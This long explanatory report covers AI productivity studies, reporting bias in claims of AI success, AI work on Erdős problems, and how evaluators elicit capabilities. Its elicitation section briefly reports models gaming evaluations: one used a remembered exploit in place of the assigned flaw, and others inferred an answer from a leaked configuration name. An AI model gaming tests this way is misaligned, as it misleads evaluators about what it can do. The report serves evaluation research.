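METR (2026) reported the results in February. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first experiment. For the returning developers, allowing AI reduced working time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time.

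METR thinks AI probably helped these developers more than in early 2025, but considers the estimates a poor guide to how much. By late 2025, many developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Another developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

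Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the developer withholds those three, the experiment will find a saving of 5%, although the saving across all ten tasks is about 28%.

The experiment had other problems too, and they don't all push the estimate the same way:

| What happened | Likely effect on the estimated time saving |
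|---|---|
| Developers with the highest hopes for AI declined to take part | Too low |
| Developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand | Too low |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too low, if this made people less willing to work without AI |
| Some developers didn't finish tasks that they had to do by hand | Too low, if these were the longest tasks |
| Some developers worked on other things while an agent ran | Too low if they counted all of that time, too high if they forgot time spent supervising |
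| Some developers chose tasks that suited agents | Too high for the work they did before AI |
| The quality of the work sometimes differed with and without AI | Could go either way |

METR considers the first two the most serious, so it thinks the true savings were probably larger than the estimates. The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker than it looks. The returning developers went from taking 19% more time to taking 18% less, but only 10 of the original 16 came back, they worked on different tasks, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

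*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a time saving of about 6% overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so developers may have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they expected far too much. To estimate how large the bias could be, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that they resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the estimate to about 20%.

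TFD offers that figure only as a rough check. The figure can't account for tasks unlike any that developers submitted, such as 20-hour jobs that AI could finish in two hours. TFD also uses a one-hour cutoff that was chosen to make the difference between tasks large. The 30% to 50% in METR's survey is the share of developers who withheld tasks, and nobody knows what share of their tasks they withheld.

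METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a more recent experiment that avoided asking anyone to give up AI. Researchers randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Everyone had eight hours of working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, which is the comparison most anecdotes about saving time make.

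### Faster at which work?

Even people who estimate their time perfectly can disagree about how much AI helps, because it changes the work they choose to do. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who writes documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A document takes one hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one.

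The engineer works eight hours a day and splits them equally between the two. That used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day. Now it produces 4 of each. There are at least three ways to calculate the gain:

- The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours, so the engineer does it 67% faster.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer does it 200% faster.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, the value has risen from about 1.8 to 4, or by 124%.

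The square root represents the idea that many pull requests are worth little without accompanying documents. As long as people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value falls between the other two figures. Most people probably estimate how long the work they have just done would have taken without AI, which gives the largest of the three figures.

The numbers can be even further apart when people use AI for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which they would never have done by hand. For example, an agent might take 20 minutes to build a researcher an elegant interactive chart that would once have taken two days. The time saved is real in a sense, but without AI the researcher would not have made the chart.

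METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, recorded by seven of its staff in January 2026, would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven. In a small sample that one person checked, nearly half of the estimated time without AI was for work that the person wouldn't otherwise have done. The transcripts also left out meetings and any tasks done without Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for half of the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done, even if all of the extra code is worth having.

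METR (2026) found the same difference between speed and value when it surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median response for value was that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Two colleagues could therefore report "three times" and "one and a half times" without disagreeing, if one meant speed and the other meant value.

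The value figures may be too high as well. Respondents recalled a median gain of 1.3-fold for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, although the trial studied different people doing different work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

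These distinctions matter most when the numbers are large. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and AI hasn't sped up the other half, a standard economic formula gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research per person

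Kwa then lowered this to about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people may ask it for code they barely need. Others at METR disagree with the estimate. Research also depends on computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that if each researcher got 2.8 times as much done, overall progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast. A programmer at Anthropic, a research manager and an executive could therefore give very different figures for the same change.

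### More code than finished software

Firms' records avoid the problem of self-assessment because they show what people produced, but researchers still have to choose which output to count. According to *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, studies that measure time almost always report improvement. The main exceptions concern how long a pull request waits for someone to review or merge it.

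That wait is important. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms with data from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with those at firms that hadn't yet. This gives a fair estimate if both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which is plausible but hard to prove.

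After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the firms didn't finish significantly more tasks or projects, and the data rule out an increase in finished output of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task should take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had grown larger.

They attribute the difference largely to code review, in which other programmers check a change before the firm uses it. After adoption, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more changes needed revision. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a month, and its programmers start submitting 123. The team will still ship only 100, or fewer if the new ones are harder to check. The programmers may correctly report that AI has transformed their work while their manager correctly reports no change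 in how much the team ships.

The results are averages over everyone in a firm, including people who rarely opened the tools, so heavy users probably gained more. The results also end in March 2026, so they don't cover models released since then.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern when they compared developers who used AI tools with those who didn't. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported in September 2026 that AI users had up to 180% more coding activity, started or worked on 50% more projects, and made 30% more releases. At the upper end, AI users had more than twice as much coding activity per release as non-users.

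Releases to popular app stores rose too, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise as much. The extra apps may have been worse or duplicated existing ones. They may also have been good, but people don't want more apps on their phones. Downloads are therefore a poor measure of how well a model writes software.

Still, a 30% increase in releases is substantial and exceeds Chen and Stratton's upper limit for finished work. The two studies compare different groups and count different things. A developer working alone can release an app without waiting for a colleague to approve it, which may explain part of the difference in results.

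### Capability and usefulness

*Capability* is what a system can do. *Usefulness* is how much better off someone is with the system than without it, which also depends on the person, the job and the work before and after the model's part. People often treat an anecdote about one as evidence about the other.

In the earlier example, the job took the engineer 55 minutes on average with AI and 45 minutes by hand. A newcomer who needed two hours by hand would save more than an hour with the same model if they could check and repair its work as quickly as the engineer, though they would probably be slower and save less. The engineer might call the model useless and the newcomer might call it brilliant, even though it succeeded equally often for both.

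Becker and colleagues, who ran METR's 2025 trial, had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often write the core of a correct solution to tasks from several of the projects in the trial. The agents usually left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a developer would still have had work to do before submitting the code. Using a model can take longer than doing a whole task by hand, even when the model can do most of it. The trial therefore doesn't show that the models of the time couldn't program, though it is often cited as evidence that they couldn't.

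A model can also be useful without being very capable. Someone may save an hour a day by having a model write dozens of routine emails. The time saved is good evidence that the model is worth paying for, but little evidence of whether it could do anything hard.

The studies of firms also don't establish an upper limit on what models can do. If code review limits how much software a firm can ship, a much better programming model may barely change the firm's output. But a model that reviewed code well enough for the firm to trust it might change output a lot, even if it wrote code no better than the previous model.

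## Which results people choose to report

People don't publish every result, so their posts could give a badly wrong picture of a model even if every user timed their work correctly, judged it fairly and told the truth.

*Reporting bias* is a distortion that arises because people make some outcomes public more often than others. It can occur even when every report is accurate and nobody intends to mislead. This distinguishes it from lying and from honest misjudgment, such as when programmers in METR's trial mistakenly believed that AI had sped them up. Someone whose chatbot solves an old problem has a reason to talk about it, but people usually don't report attempts that got nowhere. Checking the reports one by one won't reveal the bias, because the missing information is about attempts that nobody described.

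### How a success rate of 1.5% can look like 55%

Suppose 1,000 people each give a model a hard problem, and it succeeds 1.5% of the time. Fifteen people get a solution and 985 don't. If 80% of the people who got a solution post about it and only 1% of the others do, readers see 12 successes and about 10 failures. More than half of the posts report a success, even though the model failed 98.5% of the time.

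The general formula is short:

odds of success among posts = true odds of success × (share of successes posted ÷ share of failures posted)

Here the true odds are 15 to 985, or about 0.015, and people are 80 times as likely to post a success as a failure. The product is about 1.2, which corresponds to 55%. With the same posting habits, other success rates would look like this:

| True success rate | Successes as a share of posts |
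|---|---|
| 0.15% | 11% |
| 1.5% | 55% |
| 15% | 93% |
| 50% | 99% |

Selective posting hides progress as well as failure. A model that improved from 15% to 50% would solve more than three times as many problems, but the mix of posts would hardly change. Readers can't estimate the true success rate from the posts unless they know how much more likely people are to post a success than a failure. The 80% and 1% here are invented, and real figures are hard to get because people who don't post leave no record of their results.

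Sharing further distorts the mix of results people see. If readers pass on each success five times as often as each failure, successes make up 86% of that mix.

### Solutions that were already in the library

The best-documented case comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, ranging from minor curiosities to questions central to whole fields. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a public website in 2023. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Anyone can give a problem from the list to a chatbot and post the answer, so the list became an informal test of AI.

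The site listed some problems as open only because nobody had noticed that they were already solved. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, typed problem 339 into ChatGPT, which pointed to a paper containing a solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had gone to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

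This was a useful literature search, but some people at OpenAI presented it as more than that. Kevin Weil, then a vice president there, posted about GPT-5's solutions and deleted the post after a backlash, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. Bloom called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026). Much of the trouble came from the word "found", which can mean either inventing a proof or looking one up. Readers assumed that GPT-5 had invented these proofs.

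Careful amateurs made the same mistake. Early on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, announced that a model had solved problem 333 on its own. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had already settled it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes Barreto as saying he had "fallen for this twice now". The pair had a real success on 4 January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 728 and nobody could find an earlier one.

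By February, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. Most of that help was still literature search, but Scientific American counted at least two cases in which a model had constructed an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input. Someone could therefore have reported either that AI had helped solve about 100 of the problems or that it had solved only a handful by itself.

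### Counting the failures

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in a post of 17 January that the reporting bias against negative results is one of the biggest obstacles to estimating how often AI tools succeed (Tao, 2026). A person or company that tries a tool on an open problem and makes no progress has little reason to say so, Tao wrote, and a report of failure is less likely to go viral than a report of success.

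The remedy Tao was recommending was a public database, started by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, that recorded what happened when people gave Erdős problems to the leading models, including the attempts that produced nothing. Tao estimated the true success rate at one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, that is still perhaps 6 to 12 solutions, enough for a steady run of exciting announcements. But nearly all the solutions were to easy problems.

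The database can't establish that rate by itself. On its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a "solved" label means that the model *claimed* a solution, which may not have been checked. Recording every attempt removes the bias toward success, but someone still has to decide which attempts succeeded. People also use the figure of one or two percent for both the share of problems that models can solve and the share of attempts that succeed. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* attributes to Tao the estimate that 1% to 2% of the open problems were simple enough for the tools of the time to solve with minimal help. This estimate doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds, because a model might solve such a problem every time or once in ten tries.

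Tao also warned against reading much into a problem's age. The Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and mathematicians have never seriously worked on many of the easier ones. When a model solves a problem from 1975, writing that it had "resisted" everyone for fifty years could mislead readers, because the problem may have gone largely unnoticed.

Two groups at Google DeepMind did report how many problems they had tried. In January, one used Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. It solved four, or about 0.6%, and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May, the other announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Even when a group reports its attempts, the success rate depends on what it counts as a solved problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that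 the nine were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of a problem. They belonged to seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved.

### Five things missing from an announcement

Tao returned to the subject in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, naming four shortcomings of the evidence that AI can do research mathematics. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom added the fifth:

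1. People announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so outsiders have a numerator without a denominator.
2. They often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computing they paid for.
3. Skilled mathematicians may have steered the model, using prompts that nobody has published.
4. Part of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.
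5. Nobody gives different models the same problems, so it is unclear which model is better or when AI first became able to solve them.

The first two applied to OpenAI's announcement of 1 August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said each result cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a result. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumor from a mathematician's blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If that were true and each attempt had cost the full $2,000, the ten solutions would have cost about $100,000 each, counting the failed attempts.

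Barreto and Price's work shows how much a user's methods can matter. GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was. Price also repeatedly had new copies of the chatbot check earlier copies' answers. Someone who pasted in the same problem without these methods would probably have had nothing to report.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

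FrontierMath Erdős is Adamczewski and Bloom's attempt to fix these faults. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It works alone and without internet access, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

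A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom could have announced three results, but they left out of their headline figure one that few people would have omitted. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their software calculated the model's costs at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol and let it spend nearly twice as much as they intended. When they recalculated, a disproof of problem 1 had cost $405, which was over their limit, so they removed it from the score. Erdős made that conjecture in 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem.

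They then ran Astra many more times with larger budgets and different settings, and reported those runs separately:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

An ordinary announcement might have included only the first five rows. The cheapest successful run on each of those five problems cost about $320 on average. Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all the runs, or over $44,000 per solved problem, nearly 140 times that average.

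The extra runs also make the scores easier to interpret. Two solutions against none could easily be luck, but Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while four other models each tried both problems once and failed, so Astra probably is better at these two. Astra solved a few of the problems reliably, a few others occasionally, and most never, so the 3% doesn't mean that it had the same small chance of solving each one.

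The test has its own biases. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, a favorite topic of Bloom's in which all the sums of two members are different. A model can also find a correct argument and still fail because it can't express it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the proof took up 18 pages. A later version in Lean, which would have cost more than $300 to produce, ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

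A list of open problems also leaves out everything that AI has already solved. The unit distance conjecture would have been an obvious choice for the benchmark if the model had not already resolved it. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of this caliber before August. If he had drawn up the list in April, the same models would presumably have looked better on it, at least until their training data included the answers.

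Astra's 3% in August came from some of the hardest problems on the site. Tao's one or two percent in January covered all the open problems, and the solved ones were among the easiest. The similar percentages therefore don't show that little had changed.

### Rare successes and famous proofs

AI's greatest successes in mathematics came the same year. The model overturned what most mathematicians had believed about the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had discovered. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One paper proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November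 Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, whose community certified it the next day.

These proofs don't conflict with a benchmark score of 3%, or even 0%. One success in thousands of tries is enough to produce a famous proof, while the benchmark measures how often a model succeeds. The people who produced the proofs also worked under different conditions from the benchmark's.

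OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased internal model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note that the weaker Riemann result didn't come from the company's standard procedure, and infer that it needed far more computing than the rest. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, for the full hypothesis, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Epoch's agents had a spending limit of $300 and no mathematician to guide them.

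The October release also included the number of problems OpenAI had given the model, about 4,000, so the 372 results make a rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%. By their count, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, which lowers it to about 4%. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October. All of these rates describe the same release, so someone who quotes one without saying what it counts has decided for the reader which results to count.

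OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That average leaves out the 3,600 or so problems without a reported result. If the model spent as long on each of those, the total comes to about 32 hours per result. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance most of the proofs involved.

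The benchmark's score went out of date quickly. By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), many of them in OpenAI's release, according to the benchmark's own page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This count pools everyone's attempts, whatever they cost, so it isn't a score for any one model. But Bloom had fixed the list before anyone announced these solutions, so nobody could have chosen the problems to make AI look good. Anyone who still cites the 3% and the zeros as the state of AI mathematics in December is leaving out most of what has happened since.

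### Failures spread too

Skeptics, like enthusiasts, select which results to report. In Wong's February 2026 interview, *The Edge of Mathematics*, Tao describes a big crowd that badly wants AI success stories and "an equal and opposite crowd" that wants to dismiss all progress.

The AI failures that spread most widely are funny ones. In 2024, people shared answers in which AI products recommended gluing cheese to pizza, suggested eating one small rock a day, or said that "strawberry" has two Rs. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that the people who asked these questions already knew the right answers and mostly wanted wrong ones to laugh at and share. Sharing a wrong answer brings attention online and sometimes money, and it gives news sites a story that readers will click on.

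The worked example also works in reverse. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model a trick question that it gets right 99.5% of the time. Five get a silly answer, and four of them post it. Of the 995 who get a correct answer, perhaps one posts it. Readers see five posts, four of them about a failure, and conclude that the model can't answer a question any child would get right.

People choose which questions to report, as well as which answers. Someone might try 200 riddles and post the one the model gets wrong, while someone else tries 200 theorems and posts the one it proves. Both results are true, but readers don't learn how the model did on the other 199. After a riddle goes viral, thousands of people try it and post screenshots, which look like thousands of separate failures although they all come from a single weakness.

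Sarkar argues that a question can become a running joke only if the model reliably gets it wrong, because people want to try it for themselves. A famous failure is therefore less likely to be a fluke than one that a stranger mentions once. It is good evidence of how that version of the product answers that question, but poor evidence about anything else. Sarkar's essay is an interpretation of online culture, without counts of who asked what or why, and its examples date from late 2024. But the car-wash clips of 2026 fit its description well.

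People rarely share dull failures, even though a model that gets a depreciation figure slightly wrong may cost a firm far more than one that repeats a joke about rocks.

The public sometimes sees mostly failures because anyone can post results. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians issued a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten problems they had solved but not published. Strangers sent in many confidently worded proofs written by their chatbots. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, looked over many of them and found them largely bogus. Most of the senders could not tell a good proof from a bad one, so they didn't filter out the failures. That same month OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) published an internal model's attempts at all ten problems. At least five were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*,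 although experts rejected one that the company had been confident about. Someone who judged AI by the proofs on social media that week would have badly underrated it.

Critics can be careless with numbers too. theHigherGeometer calculated a success rate of about 2% from the rumor about 500 problems and remarked that this was a lot less shiny, but the figure still rested on a rumor. Some writers on the unit distance proof cite the embarrassment of October 2025 as a reason for doubt, but Bloom, who had objected most sharply to the earlier claim, verified the new one.

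### Who gains from which story

AI companies have good reason to publish their best results, which attract customers, investors and staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, advertises 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench. But Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, which, like Tier 4, comes from Epoch AI. The Tier 4 problems are very hard but have known answers, while the Erdős problems had no known answers. A company that cites the 98% and a critic who cites the 3% are both quoting Epoch accurately.

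Vendors that build products on a model benefit when people think well of it. The maker of Devin, a coding agent, tested Astra before release and planned to offer it in Devin on launch day. Its testimonial appears on Astra's launch page. OpenAI chose which testers to quote, and a disappointed company would have had no reason to submit a testimonial. The praise may still be sincere and correct.

The reward for enthusiasts is often credit for being first, which encourages them to post before searching the literature thoroughly. The rewards can be considerable. Barreto and Price, both in their early twenties, are now co-authors with Tao on a paper about another Erdős problem. Bloom complains of people without much mathematical background who post proofs of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. They lose little if the proof is wrong, and checking it takes someone else days.

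Skeptics gain a reputation for not being taken in, and an audience of people who are tired of hype or worried about their work. Some of those worries are well founded. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta that he had stopped working on them because there was no point once AI had started to solve them.

Experts who judge the results may have a stake as well, because the companies are hiring from the small group of people who can assess their claims. Jacob Tsimerman praised the unit distance proof in OpenAI's companion paper in May, and in July announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI. Sawhney had already joined the company. Carlo Pagano, who had worked on Erdős problems with Google DeepMind, took a joint position there. This doesn't make their judgments wrong. Tim Gowers, another leading mathematician, also thought highly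 of the unit distance proof, and it has since been verified in Lean.

Even a sincere survey of opinion can over-represent some reactions. Two days after OpenAI's October release, the website Proofs and Prompts invited mathematicians to send in short reactions, and more than a hundred appeared. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens describes the weaker Riemann result as something that had seemed like science fiction. Mathematicians who were indifferent had less reason to write in, so the page is a good record of what people felt but can't show how common each reaction was.

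### Who gets to try the model first

Before a model's release, only the company and the people it invites can report on it, including on its failures. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organizations first and to paying users over the following days. When OpenAI published the October proofs, it had not released the model behind them, so no outsider could try that model on a new problem and see whether it failed.

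The choice of which results to report matters more than it did a year ago. Until the spring of 2026, most of the new AI results on Bloom's site came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots, which surprised him, Quanta reports. Anyone who doubted such a result could try the same model. Since then, the most striking results have begun to come from models inside the companies, which outsiders can't try.

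Invited testers can be frank about a model's failures. Epoch had its version of Astra before the public did and reported 66 failures out of 68. But Epoch's business is measurement, and it had published the rules of its test. A tester who hopes to be invited again, or who sells a product that depends on the model, has less reason to dwell on what went wrong.

Early access can also make a model seem to get worse just after its launch. Suppose 50 organizations try a model before release, 30 of them like it, and the launch page quotes ten of those 30. A week later, a million people have access. If they react as the testers did, 400,000 of them are disappointed, and many complain, even though the model hasn't changed since before the launch.

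## What anecdotes mean for capability elicitation

Selective posting makes it very hard to tell from anecdotes how often a model succeeds at a task, but one verified success still shows that the model can do it. This matters for *capability elicitation*, which means getting the best performance a model can give on a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this in areas such as hacking and criminal misuse, because a test that misses an ability also underestimates what a skilled or malicious user could achieve.

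### The lower-bound argument

Testers rely on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system has done a task, it can do that task.
2. If an attempt fails, this shows only that one attempt, with those instructions, tools and limits, did not work.
3. So the best performance anyone has measured is a lower bound on what the model can do. More work may raise it, but failures can't lower it.

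The conclusion holds only if the success was real and was the model's own.

### When a success proves less than it seems

A model can succeed by remembering something instead of working it out. ExploitBench, the hacking test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and requires a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in.

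OpenAI thought memory might have inflated the 100% score, so it built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On that version, OpenAI reported scores of 39% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the new flaws could be harder and the 100% score pooled five attempts at each flaw. During the second test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have remembered.

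Answers can leak from the test itself. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. The name of a setting on the test computer included the phrase "single_true", and some interim versions of the model inferred from it that there was only one. OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

A person may also have supplied some of the ability that an anecdote credits to the model. When OpenAI had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, the supervising experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. Users rarely work under such a rule. Someone who spends a weekend guiding a model through an attack has shown what a person and a model can do together. This matters because attackers can guide models too, but it doesn't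 show that the model could have succeeded alone.

Models sometimes solve tasks by luck, so McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent runs. They also removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, because models could submit many answers to each question and, with feedback after each guess, would have found the right option by elimination.

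The lower-bound argument applies to single tasks, but it can fail for scores. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 20 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each prompt. The best prompt will typically score about 70% by chance. A tester who reports that figure overstates the model's success rate, even though every success was genuine. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

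### What a failure shows

Failures are weak evidence about what a model can do, but a long run of them makes a high success rate unlikely under the same conditions. To judge whether other conditions would help, a tester has to find out why the attempts failed.

In guidelines for testers, METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Type of failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
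| Spurious | Has little to do with ability, and one fix works on nearly all tasks | The harness cuts off the end of the instructions |
| Real | Has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea |
| Tradeoff | Has a fix that may cause trouble on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens |

METR had not tested whether failures fall into these groups, and called its advice informed guesswork. The distinction is still useful for interpreting anecdotes. "It refused" and "it misunderstood the chemistry" both describe failures, but a user with a different version of the model might never encounter the refusal.

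One of AISI's failed tests shows why the cause of a failure matters. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the office network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A later version completed the attack in three of ten attempts, but it may have been more capable, so its success doesn't prove that the earlier version could have done the same.

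### Removing obstacles and adding tools

Elicitation usually starts with the obstacles that are easiest to remove. For example, METR has testers read the record of each failed run on practice tasks and fix the most important causes before they measure the model on separate test tasks.

Refusals are a common obstacle in tests of dangerous knowledge. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. An adjustment that leaves out refused questions assumes the model would have done equally well on them. OpenAI avoids that assumption in some tests by using a version of the model it trained not to refuse.

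Mistakes in the setup can also distort a score. OpenAI misconfigured HealthBench, a test of medical advice, when it tested Astra, so it revised the results 19 days after publishing them.

The instructions come next. METR treats a failure as spurious if the model lacked a few facts that would help on every task, such as today's date or how its tools work, so the tester can add them to the prompt. If the model needs a hint about one particular task, METR counts the failure as real.

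Then the tester adds tools. At a minimum, METR wants a model to be able to reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see the results, and keep track of a task too long for its input limit. Leaving out a feature like these can hide much of what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled once the harness retained its reasoning.

According to AISI's summary of earlier research, elicitation techniques could improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute. Companies now build many of those techniques into their products, so applying the same multiple to a current coding agent would probably count some of the gains twice.

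### More tries

If a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent try, it fails every one of *k* tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that completes a task in 5% of tries has a 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, chance of completing it at least once in 16 independent tries. Someone who makes 16 tries in an afternoon will probably see it succeed, even though the model is no better than before and still fails nearly every try.

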